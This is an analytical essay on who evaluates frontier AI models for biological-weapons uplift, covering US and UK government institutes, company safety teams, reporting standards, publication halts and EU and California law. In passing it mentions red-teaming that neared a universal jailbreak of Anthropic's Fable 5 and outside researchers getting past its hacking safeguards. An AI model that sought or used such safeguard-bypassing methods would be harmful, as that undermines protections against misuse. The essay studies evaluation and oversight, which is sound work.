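Some critics suspect companies of the opposite bias, toward overstating the danger. A developer that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that the model is powerful. If lawmakers believe the warning, they may write rules that a large developer can meet more easily than a new one. Such rules could be hardest on rivals that let people download their models, since those rivals can't filter what users do with them.

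The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised a public attack on Anthropic's reputation the day before the company's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), the signatories accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and Rumman Chowdhury, the evaluator who criticised companies for grading their own tests.

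The signatories have interests too, and several run AI businesses. The organisers have described their role in two ways. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a coalition, but six days later it wrote in its newsletter that it had led the statement.

The statement concerns AI that improves itself and doesn't mention biology. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of profiting from a reputation for safety, not of inventing dangers. They are right that the company has weakened its commitments about the future, though GovAI notes that it didn't lower any protection already in place. They also wrote that Anthropic did this "quietly", which is an unfair description of the February change, since the company announced and explained it at length. The word better fits the three later versions that Anthropic brought into effect between April 2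 and May 26. It put marked-up copies on its website, but a casual reader could easily have missed the new wording for CB-2.

In February, Karnofsky gave Anthropic's side of the argument about its pledges. He objected to people treating the policy as a "sacred cow" and asked them to judge each revision on its merits.

The S-1 offers some evidence against the idea that warnings about danger are good for business. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so the warning need not be a boast about the product. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic had played the danger down a good deal, whereas a company that believed fear sold shares would have played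 it up.

Anthropic's public statements on AI safety have also made it enemies in Washington. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company told investors its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry. Anthropic's safety views may not have caused all of these disputes, but if it warns of danger to win favourable rules, the strategy has not worked well with the current administration.

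The clearest mistake Anthropic has admitted in biology was underestimating the risk from known weapons, which it rated "very low" in February 2026. One mistake doesn't establish a pattern, but a company that wanted to frighten people about biological weapons is unlikely to have started with such a low rating.

### The White House and the American centre

The American centre has no product to sell, but its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired that person within days, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News on November 8. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By November the centre still had only an acting director, who also headed its parent agency, NIST.

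White House officials have meanwhile gained influence over the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 12, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

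Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two asked for anonymity to protect current staff, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that politics could affect decisions on matters including bioweapons, and that the centre might change or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. Neither news report describes an altered finding, and both rely on unnamed officials. But because the centre has stopped publishing its reports, outsiders would be unlikely to notice a change.

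Others argue that working closely with the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Anthropic's share sale raised about 8,000 times the centre's annual budget. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so the centre's whole budget would pay for five such trials and leave almost nothing for salaries. Its contract with Signature Science, worth up to $3 million, could take almost a third of a year's budget.

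The extra money had not arrived by November, about seven months after Lutnick's invitation, but Congress sets budgets annually and an increase could take longer. It is easier to see how the centre could gain influence, since its warnings about a model would matter more if the people deciding how to respond heard them directly from the centre. In October President Trump gave Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the additional role of "AI czar". Clayton could help the centre get the classified knowledge about attackers that supporters of government testing value. But Trump also gave him the task of coordinating efforts to keep America ahead in AI, and a finding that delayed a leading American model would make that harder.

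Trump has also favored leaving safety to the companies. In September he asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By the time of the investigation, his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

Political direction could make the centre too harsh as well as too lenient. Trump attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on social media in September. The centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, and Anthropic mentioned that framework in its S-1 when it described its difficulties with Washington. Biological test results are often ambiguous, so an official who wanted to punish one company or help another could choose a strict or generous reading without changing any data. A politically directed tester's bias could change with the president's opinion of each developer, which would make it harder for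 outsiders to predict than a company safety team's bias.

The Associated Press compared the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars. That agency also belongs to a department under the president's control, but it publishes its crash data and sets national standards. Congress gave the agency its duties by law, while the AI centre's duties come largely from the executive branch. The agency can buy the cars it tests from ordinary dealers, but the centre has to ask the developer for any model that is not yet on sale.

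### Ministers, partners and former colleagues in Britain

The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about $80 million a year, so it has less need of outside money. It began as a taskforce whose chair reported to the prime minister, then spent more than two and a half years in the science and technology department. In July 2026 it moved to the Cabinet Office, which brought it closer to the prime minister again. It published two studies on biology three months later, so being closer has not stopped it from publishing.

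Ministers decide what the UK's AI Security Institute works on. When they renamed it in February 2025, they announced that it would concentrate on security and not cover bias or freedom of speech. Biological weapons stayed in its remit, but no act of Parliament lists the risks it must test for, so a later minister could narrow the remit again.

On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The government is therefore seeking Anthropic's help while another part of it looks for dangers in the company's models. The AI Biosecurity Lab creates a similar problem on a larger scale, because a minister who relies on Anthropic's and OpenAI's contributions to it may be reluctant to publicise a finding against either company. Anthropic has also backed the Alignment Project, a research fund the institute launched in 2025.

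None of this gives a company control over a test result. The institute's dependence on access is more direct, because it tests unreleased models only with their developers' consent. Its budget is far larger than SecureBio's, but it depends on developers for the next model in much the same way. The institute also left the models' names out of its *Trends Report*, which spared each company from comparison with its rivals.

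People also move between the institute and the companies. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

The institute could hardly do its job without such people. Someone who has worked on frontier models knows how to get their best performance in a test, and may notice when a company has supplied an unusually weak version. But a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it, and former colleagues may share assumptions about which risks matter. Irving's later conduct is slight evidence against the worry about loyalty. After leaving the institute, he co-founded an organisation called Resolution and signed the November statement against Anthropic, one of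 the institute's partners. Because he was no longer a civil servant, his signature is weak evidence of how freely current staff can criticise a company.

### What protects each evaluator

Government testers must follow rules that don't apply to company staff. American law generally forbids federal employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest. The British civil service requires impartiality, and its staff may need permission to take certain jobs outside government. These rules reduce personal conflicts of interest, but they don't stop a minister or president from directing the work.

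| Evaluator | Who pays and directs it | What protects its judgement | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety team | The company, whose chief executive shares the final decision | Anonymous reporting of breaches; many staff can read the full risk report; yearly outside check of procedures | Regular outside review of its biological conclusions; a final decision-maker with no stake in sales |
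| The American centre (CAISSI) | Congress sets the budget; the Commerce Department and White House direct the work | No product to sell; federal rules on conflicts of interest | A permanent director; duties fixed by law; a right to test unreleased models |
| UK AISI | The British government, through the Cabinet Office | No product to sell; a larger budget; civil service rules | Duties fixed by law; a right to test unreleased models; distance from ministers who want the companies' help |
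| Third-party evaluators such as SecureBio and METR | Donors, governments and, for some, developers | Published terms on funding and editorial control; freedom from ministers | Secure income; a right to test unreleased models |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level, and could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals. Anthropic has argued that no well-established organisations exist to review its reports more widely. GovAI replies that the company could help create them by promising to use them. Under the February policy, Anthropic appoints its own reviewers. It requires them to be free of major conflicts of interest, but a reviewer who wants to be chosen again still has a reason to be lenient. A joint fund or a public body could choose the reviewers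 instead.

A president could leave the American centre without a permanent leader even if the House committee's draft bill gave it a basis in law. The car safety agency has had statutory duties for more than half a century, but it went without a Senate-confirmed administrator for more than five years, from 2017 to 2022.

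## What each evaluator may see and publish

An evaluator with no stake in the result can still get it wrong if it sees too little. Judging biological risk requires access to both the model and knowledge of the threat. Access to the model means enough time with the right version and a look at the developer's internal evidence. Knowledge of the threat includes who might attack and what held back earlier weapons programmes, and much of it is secret. Company teams have access to the model and governments have knowledge of the threat, but no evaluator has both in full.

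### Who sees what

| Evaluator | Time with a model before release | Versions without safeguards | Internal evidence | Secret knowledge of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | From training onwards | Whenever it wants them | All of it | Only what a government shares |
| The American centre (CAISSI) | As agreed with each developer | Frequently | What developers hand over | Through other agencies; its own remit is unclassified testing |
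| UK AISI | As agreed with each developer | Anthropic and OpenAI have supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards | What developers hand over | Open to it as a government body, but it doesn't publish how much it uses |
| Outside evaluators | One to three weeks in recent SecureBio tests | Sometimes | Rarely, as in METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | Generally none |

An evaluator's time with a model limits which tests it can run. The June 2026 White House order on AI security invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before anyone else outside the company gets them. That is long enough for benchmarks, red-teaming or a 16-hour planning exercise like Anthropic's, but too short for RAND's planning trial, which gave teams seven weeks, or Active Site's laboratory trial, which took eight weeks.

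Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which describes the testing framework that followed from the order, reports that officials have also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. Testing a late version gives a more accurate result. Anthropic, for example, suspected that the early version of Mythos 5.1 used in most of its human tests had worse weaknesses than the final one. But late testing leaves a company little time to fix any problems the testers find.

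Axios' sources said that employees would have limited access to a model during the government's review, and that it would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Those precautions would make theft harder, but if they also applied to the company's safety team, it would lose testing time in the last month before launch. The published accounts don't mention an exemption for the team.

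A tester who receives only the public version of a model may record refusals and learn little about what the model can do, as SecureBio found with GPT-5.5. Readers of company reports can face the same problem. McCaslin and colleagues note a complaint that some developers report only results obtained with safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

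Outsiders can get some evidence only if the company tells them about it or lets them read its documents. For example, no test of Claude would have revealed that Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms, or that the lowest answer offered in a staff survey was "unlikely".

A developer can give cleared officials access to its model within a day, but officials can't show classified records to a developer's staff until those staff have clearance. The practical way to combine the model with classified knowledge is therefore to give cleared officials the model, which the American centre's agreements with companies allow. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the centre's TRAINS taskforce was built for rapid response but has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use.

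Under this arrangement, a company whose model does badly on a classified test may learn the verdict without the reasons, and would then struggle to fix the problem. The June order lets officials share their assessments from the hacking tests it requires with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves room for an explanation of those results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that sensitive details about models could become a target for attackers if they are gathered in federal systems.

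### Full detail or silence

A complete account of a biological test would include the tasks, the model's best answers, the graders' reasons and any weaknesses in the safeguards. Someone planning an attack could use all of these. McCaslin and colleagues also worry about drawing attention to a danger that attackers might not have considered.

If evaluators publish nothing, the public has only the company's word that a model is safe enough to release. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars and that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They offer these cases as warnings, not accusations against AI companies. They also say that safety staff and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure before a launch, which makes honest errors more likely. Outsiders can't catch an error in a method they haven't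 seen.

The dilemma applies to tasks and answers, but not to harmless details such as the number of participants or the highest possible score. Evaluators also keep benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them, but publishing one example would avoid most of that risk and still show readers what the questions are like.

SecureBio and Anthropic cut sensitive material from the reports they publish, so readers have to trust whoever made the cuts. Developers also share details confidentially with national institutes, and UK AISI sends its chemical and biological findings back to companies and allied governments. A second group of experts can then look for mistakes, but the public doesn't hear whether they found any.

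McCaslin and colleagues propose pairing confidential sharing with a public statement. A developer would give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a national AI institute, and print that party's statement in its own report. Readers would then know which organisation had seen the withheld material and what it thought. This would take little effort and disclose nothing dangerous, and it seems the best of the compromises. But it requires a third party that is free to speak publicly, and in the United States the obvious candidate has mostly stopped publishing.

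### Scoring the companies' reports

The proposal is part of STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat a test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, how testers drew out the model's best performance, how the model scored, how people scored, and how the company interpreted the results. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

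Some of STREAM's criteria would quickly expose a weak argument. A company should state which result would rule a danger in or out, and which safeguards were on during the test. It should also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about them. But STREAM covers only reporting, so a company could meet every criterion by clearly describing a poor test.

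*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025 by three of STREAM's authors, applies STREAM to model reports from spring 2025. It gives these scores, which count both partly and fully met criteria.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long written questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
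| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The companies did better collectively than any of them did alone. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. For example, on SecureBio's virology test, the VCT, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each could have improved its report by adding what the others included.

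No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included an example question or fully described how testers had drawn out the model's best performance. None specified what evidence would prove the company's conclusions wrong. This is the most serious omission, because a company that never specifies such evidence can explain away any score. The omission persisted into 2026. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does give the score that would raise concern on each test, but Anthropic still hasn't published what result would put a model over the CB-2 threshold.

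Missing details can change what a score appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the VCT, which suggested no progress. It used a version in which the model picks one answer. When SecureBio ran its recommended version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but not how that format affected the result.

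In its report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When researchers added expert scores from other sources, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The VCT comparison favors Gemini because the experts took the harder version of the test. Even so, a reader of the original report would not have known that Gemini was near expert level.

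Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. OpenAI had already shown in another report that a company can print a question with the dangerous parts blacked out.

The scores are a rough guide. They give the same weight to the number of questions in a test as to the evidence that would overturn a company's conclusion. Deciding whether a report met a criterion took judgement, although two analysts scored most tests independently and the companies had a chance to object. The reports also predate STREAM, so the companies weren't ignoring a standard they knew about. On the other hand, the researchers picked three of the most detailed reports, and some other developers published too little to score.

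STREAM's first version also leaves out expert red-teaming and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. This matters more now than it did in 2025, because Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 rests mainly on tests with people. A company could therefore follow STREAM closely and still say little about its most important evidence.

### The June 2026 halt

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed the AI security order, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the American centre to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while agencies implemented the order.

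That reason makes some sense for hacking. The order requires a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and a public report on the same model could reveal part of a classified result. But the order doesn't mention biology, so that reason doesn't explain why the centre should withhold biological results. In practice the centre had little to withhold, since its most detailed biological results date from late 2024. The public lost the reports it might have expected next, on the models that companies now treat as able to help novices.

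The halt was partial, as the centre later published its joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3's hacking abilities and draft guidance on uplift evaluations. Neither contains a biological result for any model.

Members of both parties objected. On June 30 the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the two White House officials closest to the centre's work, about the reported order to stop publishing. Senator Budd's office (2026) released the letter. On August 3 five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

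Ten days later Khanna (2026), a California congressman and the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary. He asked about the centre's lack of a permanent leader and why it had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. His complaint is narrower than Budd's and suggests that the centre had cut some subjects from its public work as well as whole reports.

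### The unpublished framework

The June order also required agencies to design the voluntary framework for testing models before release. Officials finished it by the August 1 deadline, but the White House did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). White House staff went through it with invited companies on August 4, and the rest of the industry had to guess its contents. Nolan (2026) reported on the resulting complaints in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

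Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes what it sees as abuses of presidential power, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On September 1 it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but doesn't trust this administration to treat companies fairly under rules that nobody else can read.

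In September the two sides reached an agreement, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. In a letter of October 30 the cyber director's office said it was withholding everything it had found, 30 records with 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them:

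- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government offered as the record on legal authority. It cited the same protection for internal deliberations and advice.
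- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model. The government cited national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality, because it had drawn the names from companies' customer lists.

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with officials' earlier statements. That exemption protects only information the government has properly classified, and the June order requires classifying only the process for measuring hacking abilities. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) reports that in August an unnamed White House official defended the secrecy by saying the administration would not necessarily share material widely just because it was unclassified. The government may have classified the framework since then, or the text may reveal something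 about the classified tests. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claims by November 6.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew exactly where a threshold lay could present its model so that it fell just below, and a foreign government could learn what American testers can detect. Customers may not want rivals to know that they have early access. None of these reasons obviously applies to basic rules such as which dangers count, who does the testing and how a company can dispute a result. Agencies normally have to release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, but the government says these 60 pages have no such part.

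### Biology or only hacking

The public evidence suggests that the framework is mainly about hacking. Under the June order, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" because of its advanced hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting cyber, science and defence officials, and the order names no health or biodefence agency among them. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the finished tests as cybersecurity assessments.

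Axios' sources described a covered model under the framework as one with closed weights, state-of-the-art abilities and "national security risks", and said the framework defined neither of the last two clearly. Biological weapons are a national security risk on any ordinary reading, so if the framework's wording replaced the order's hacking test, a model could be covered because of its biological knowledge.

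A third possibility is that the government receives models based on their hacking ability, and testers then examine those models for other dangers too. The leading general-purpose models are strong at both hacking and biology, so this would cover most of the models that matter for biology. It would miss a specialised biology model with no hacking ability. It would also miss every model with downloadable weights, because the framework excludes them, though the American centre can test those without permission once they are released.

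Biological testing doesn't depend on the framework. The centre's separate agreements with developers cover national security risks generally, and its TRAINS taskforce works on chemical and biological security. But outsiders have to work out from leaks and old announcements whether the government checks new models for biological uplift. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security was clearer. According to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*, it directed the centre's predecessor to test at least two models for several dangers, including whether they could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons.

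### Britain's unnamed models

UK AISI publishes trends in AI's biology capabilities without naming the models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how quickly AI has overtaken scientists, which is useful to a government planning its defences, but readers can't use the figures to check a company's claim about a particular model.

Anonymity avoids ranking developers, and it may also help the institute get models to test, since a company that cooperates risks less embarrassment. Protecting the public from attackers is a weaker reason to leave out the names. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own models' scores on the VCT, and SecureBio names the models in its reports, so an attacker can already find out which model is most capable.

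UK AISI names models in its reports on hacking, so it has no general rule against doing so. It has been cautious about biology since at least the joint tests of 2024, when it withheld its biological results while the American institute published its own.

UK AISI could tell the public more without releasing another score. When Anthropic decides that a model falls short of CB-2, the institute could state in the company's system card whether it had tested that model and whether it agreed. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a version of this statement. It would give an attacker almost no help, and it would be the first public check by a government on a company's most important judgement about biology. The institute might lose some goodwill if it disagreed, and a developer could refuse to print the statement, but readers would notice if a later card left it out.

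## Who can act on a finding

A finding of serious uplift affects a model only if the developer chooses to act or a government can make it act. In Britain and the United States, the choice is still mostly the developer's. If UK AISI publicly disagreed with Anthropic about CB-2, for example, the company would be embarrassed but could still release the model.

### Inside a developer

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a company can respond to its own tests. On Dyno's test with gene-therapy viruses, Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models without explicit training for the task, and Anthropic warned that the same skill could help someone design dangerous viruses. It was also worried about well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's filters had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, the company widened them to catch most biology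 and chemistry requests and sent those requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic needed no outside approval to make the change, which was in place on launch day, or to relax it later. By September the filters were firing 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, while questions about life sciences research still went to weaker models. That correction was reasonable, but the testers could not have blocked a worse one, because at both Anthropic and OpenAI testers only make recommendations to the executives who decide.

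### From UK AISI to a minister

UK AISI would take the same finding to the developer, British officials and allied governments. It can't order a delay, and no British law gives ministers a specific power to hold back an AI model. Ministers could ask the developer to wait or make the disagreement public, but the institute might then lose access to the next model.

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, UK AISI had a brief period to test its safeguards for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round them across a wide range of harmful tasks. The testers made progress towards one. Anthropic disclosed this in its launch announcement and released the model anyway. The company may have been right, since it reported three weeks later that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. The test concerned hacking, but Anthropic would also decide whether a biological finding was serious enough to delay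 a release.

### From the American centre to the White House

The American centre can report a finding to the developer, the commerce secretary and the other agencies involved in its tests. President Trump's June order on AI security gives none of them a veto over a model's release. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, notes that the order doesn't require a licence, permit or clearance for a new model. A developer that learned of a worrying finding during the 30-day review could still release the model.

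Officials have other ways to influence a release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but points out that it creates classified benchmarks and a government-managed review period. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Companies have reason to listen to officials if they want government contracts or want to avoid a dispute.

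The Commerce Department can also use export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's hacking safeguards, and Reuters (2026) reported that officials feared military intelligence in China or Russia might use the models. Neither account gives biology or a government test as a reason for the order.

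Officials might use the same power after a biological finding, but it fits the problem badly because export controls restrict foreigners and an attacker could be American. A president could also again use the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to require test results, but that would give the government information without a ready-made way to stop a release.

Anthropic has since promised designated government partners earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. These partners will be able to test the safeguards as well as the model, with help from the company's technical staff and a significant amount of its computing power. This should make governments more likely to reach a finding, and to reach it in time, but the promise doesn't oblige Anthropic to act on one.

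### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show that they comply by other adequate means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

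The Code requires signatories to assess whether a model would make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks significantly easier or more damaging, which is close to the usual meaning of uplift. But although the law creates this duty to test, each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which of them are acceptable. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision.

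Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, whom they choose themselves, and give them adequate access, information and time. A company can do without them if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the full process. The other exception is for a company that searches early and finds nobody suitable, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Few organisations understand both biology and frontier models, so companies may find this second exception easy to use for biological tests.

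The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a danger, and the office can then demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it. If the results raise serious concerns, the Commission can require safeguards, restrict the model or have the company withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An outside finding of uplift has a clearer legal route to a decision in the EU than in Britain or the United States. But the Commission doesn't approve models before release, and removing a model from the European market wouldn't stop people from using it elsewhere.

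California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't give anyone the power to block a model.

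The California law covers "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a biological weapon, if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exception may miss some of the risk, because Zhang and colleagues found that novices with internet access still did badly without AI. A developer could argue that a model that found and explained public information for novices created no risk under the law. The argument would be weaker if the model diagnosed a user's own failed experiment, because that diagnosis would not be available online.

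| Where | Duty concerning biological risk | Who judges the result first | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Test the model and reduce the risk | The company, by its own criteria | Run their own tests, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, impose fines |
| California | Publish a framework, follow it and report the assessments | The company | Seek fines for breaches or false statements |
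| US federal government | None specific to AI models | The company; the American centre if the company agrees to a test | Advise, or use general powers such as export controls |
| Britain | None specific to AI models | The company; UK AISI if the company agrees to a test | Advise |

The British government promised in the King's Speech of July 2024 to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. In the United States, New York has also passed legislation on frontier models, but a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress from early June would set up a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws (Pillsbury, 2026). If the federal framework were weaker than California's law, companies could have fewer duties than they do now.

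### Who may use Mythos for biology

A developer that finds uplift can release the model to some users and not others. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, scientists who want Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, apply through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which now covers Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic says the scheme was "developed in partnership with the US government" and that it enrolled the first participants together with the government. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* gave the same account in August, when the company was still setting up the scheme. In September only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was coordinating with officials over access for foreign partners. The September announcement doesn't name the agencies that helped or explain whether officials can reject an applicant.

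In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a version of its model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed, but the version it described in September has safeguards designed for professional research and keeps all other protections in place. The later plan seems wiser, since vetting can establish where someone works but not everything they will later ask. Anthropic's misuse cases included trained scientists whose projects had both medical and military uses.

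Government involvement could help in those cases, because intelligence agencies may know more about an applicant's institute than Anthropic does. But it may also let an administration influence which scientists get the best tools, and a foreign laboratory could be denied them for reasons unrelated to biosecurity. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk without revealing any intelligence.

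OpenAI runs a similar scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company can apply for a less restricted version of its services, and OpenAI considers their governance and safety arrangements before granting access. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can hinder beneficial research.

### Anthropic's plan for a law

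Panjabi wants clear triggers for action, but neither British nor American law contains one for biological uplift. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers, including biological weapons, and publish summaries of the results. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, with enough detail for an outsider to reach much the same conclusion as someone with all the company's information.

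Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company about each danger. The developer could protect confidential information but not suppress criticism. Anthropic's proposal goes further than its own policy, which currently requires an outside review of the company's conclusions only in narrow circumstances.

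Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that a government agency rate evaluators on rigour and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Developers could also pay evaluators through a common fund. Random assignment would need more biology evaluators than exist today.

Anthropic is less definite about enforcement and offers options. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

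One limit that Anthropic says lawmakers could set to prevent abuse is to bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. This would cause a problem for biology. If a classified government test found serious uplift while the company and its outside evaluator found none, the agency would have no grounds to act, even though the government's secret knowledge is the main reason for it to run tests. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting a government body serve as the independent evaluator. Anthropic would like governments to become capable of that role eventually, so the problem may be temporary.

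A larger weakness is that the proposal doesn't require the outside review to finish before a release. A model could be in public use for months before anyone published a disagreement, as happened with METR's review of Anthropic's February report. That would be too late for a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

### More support or more power

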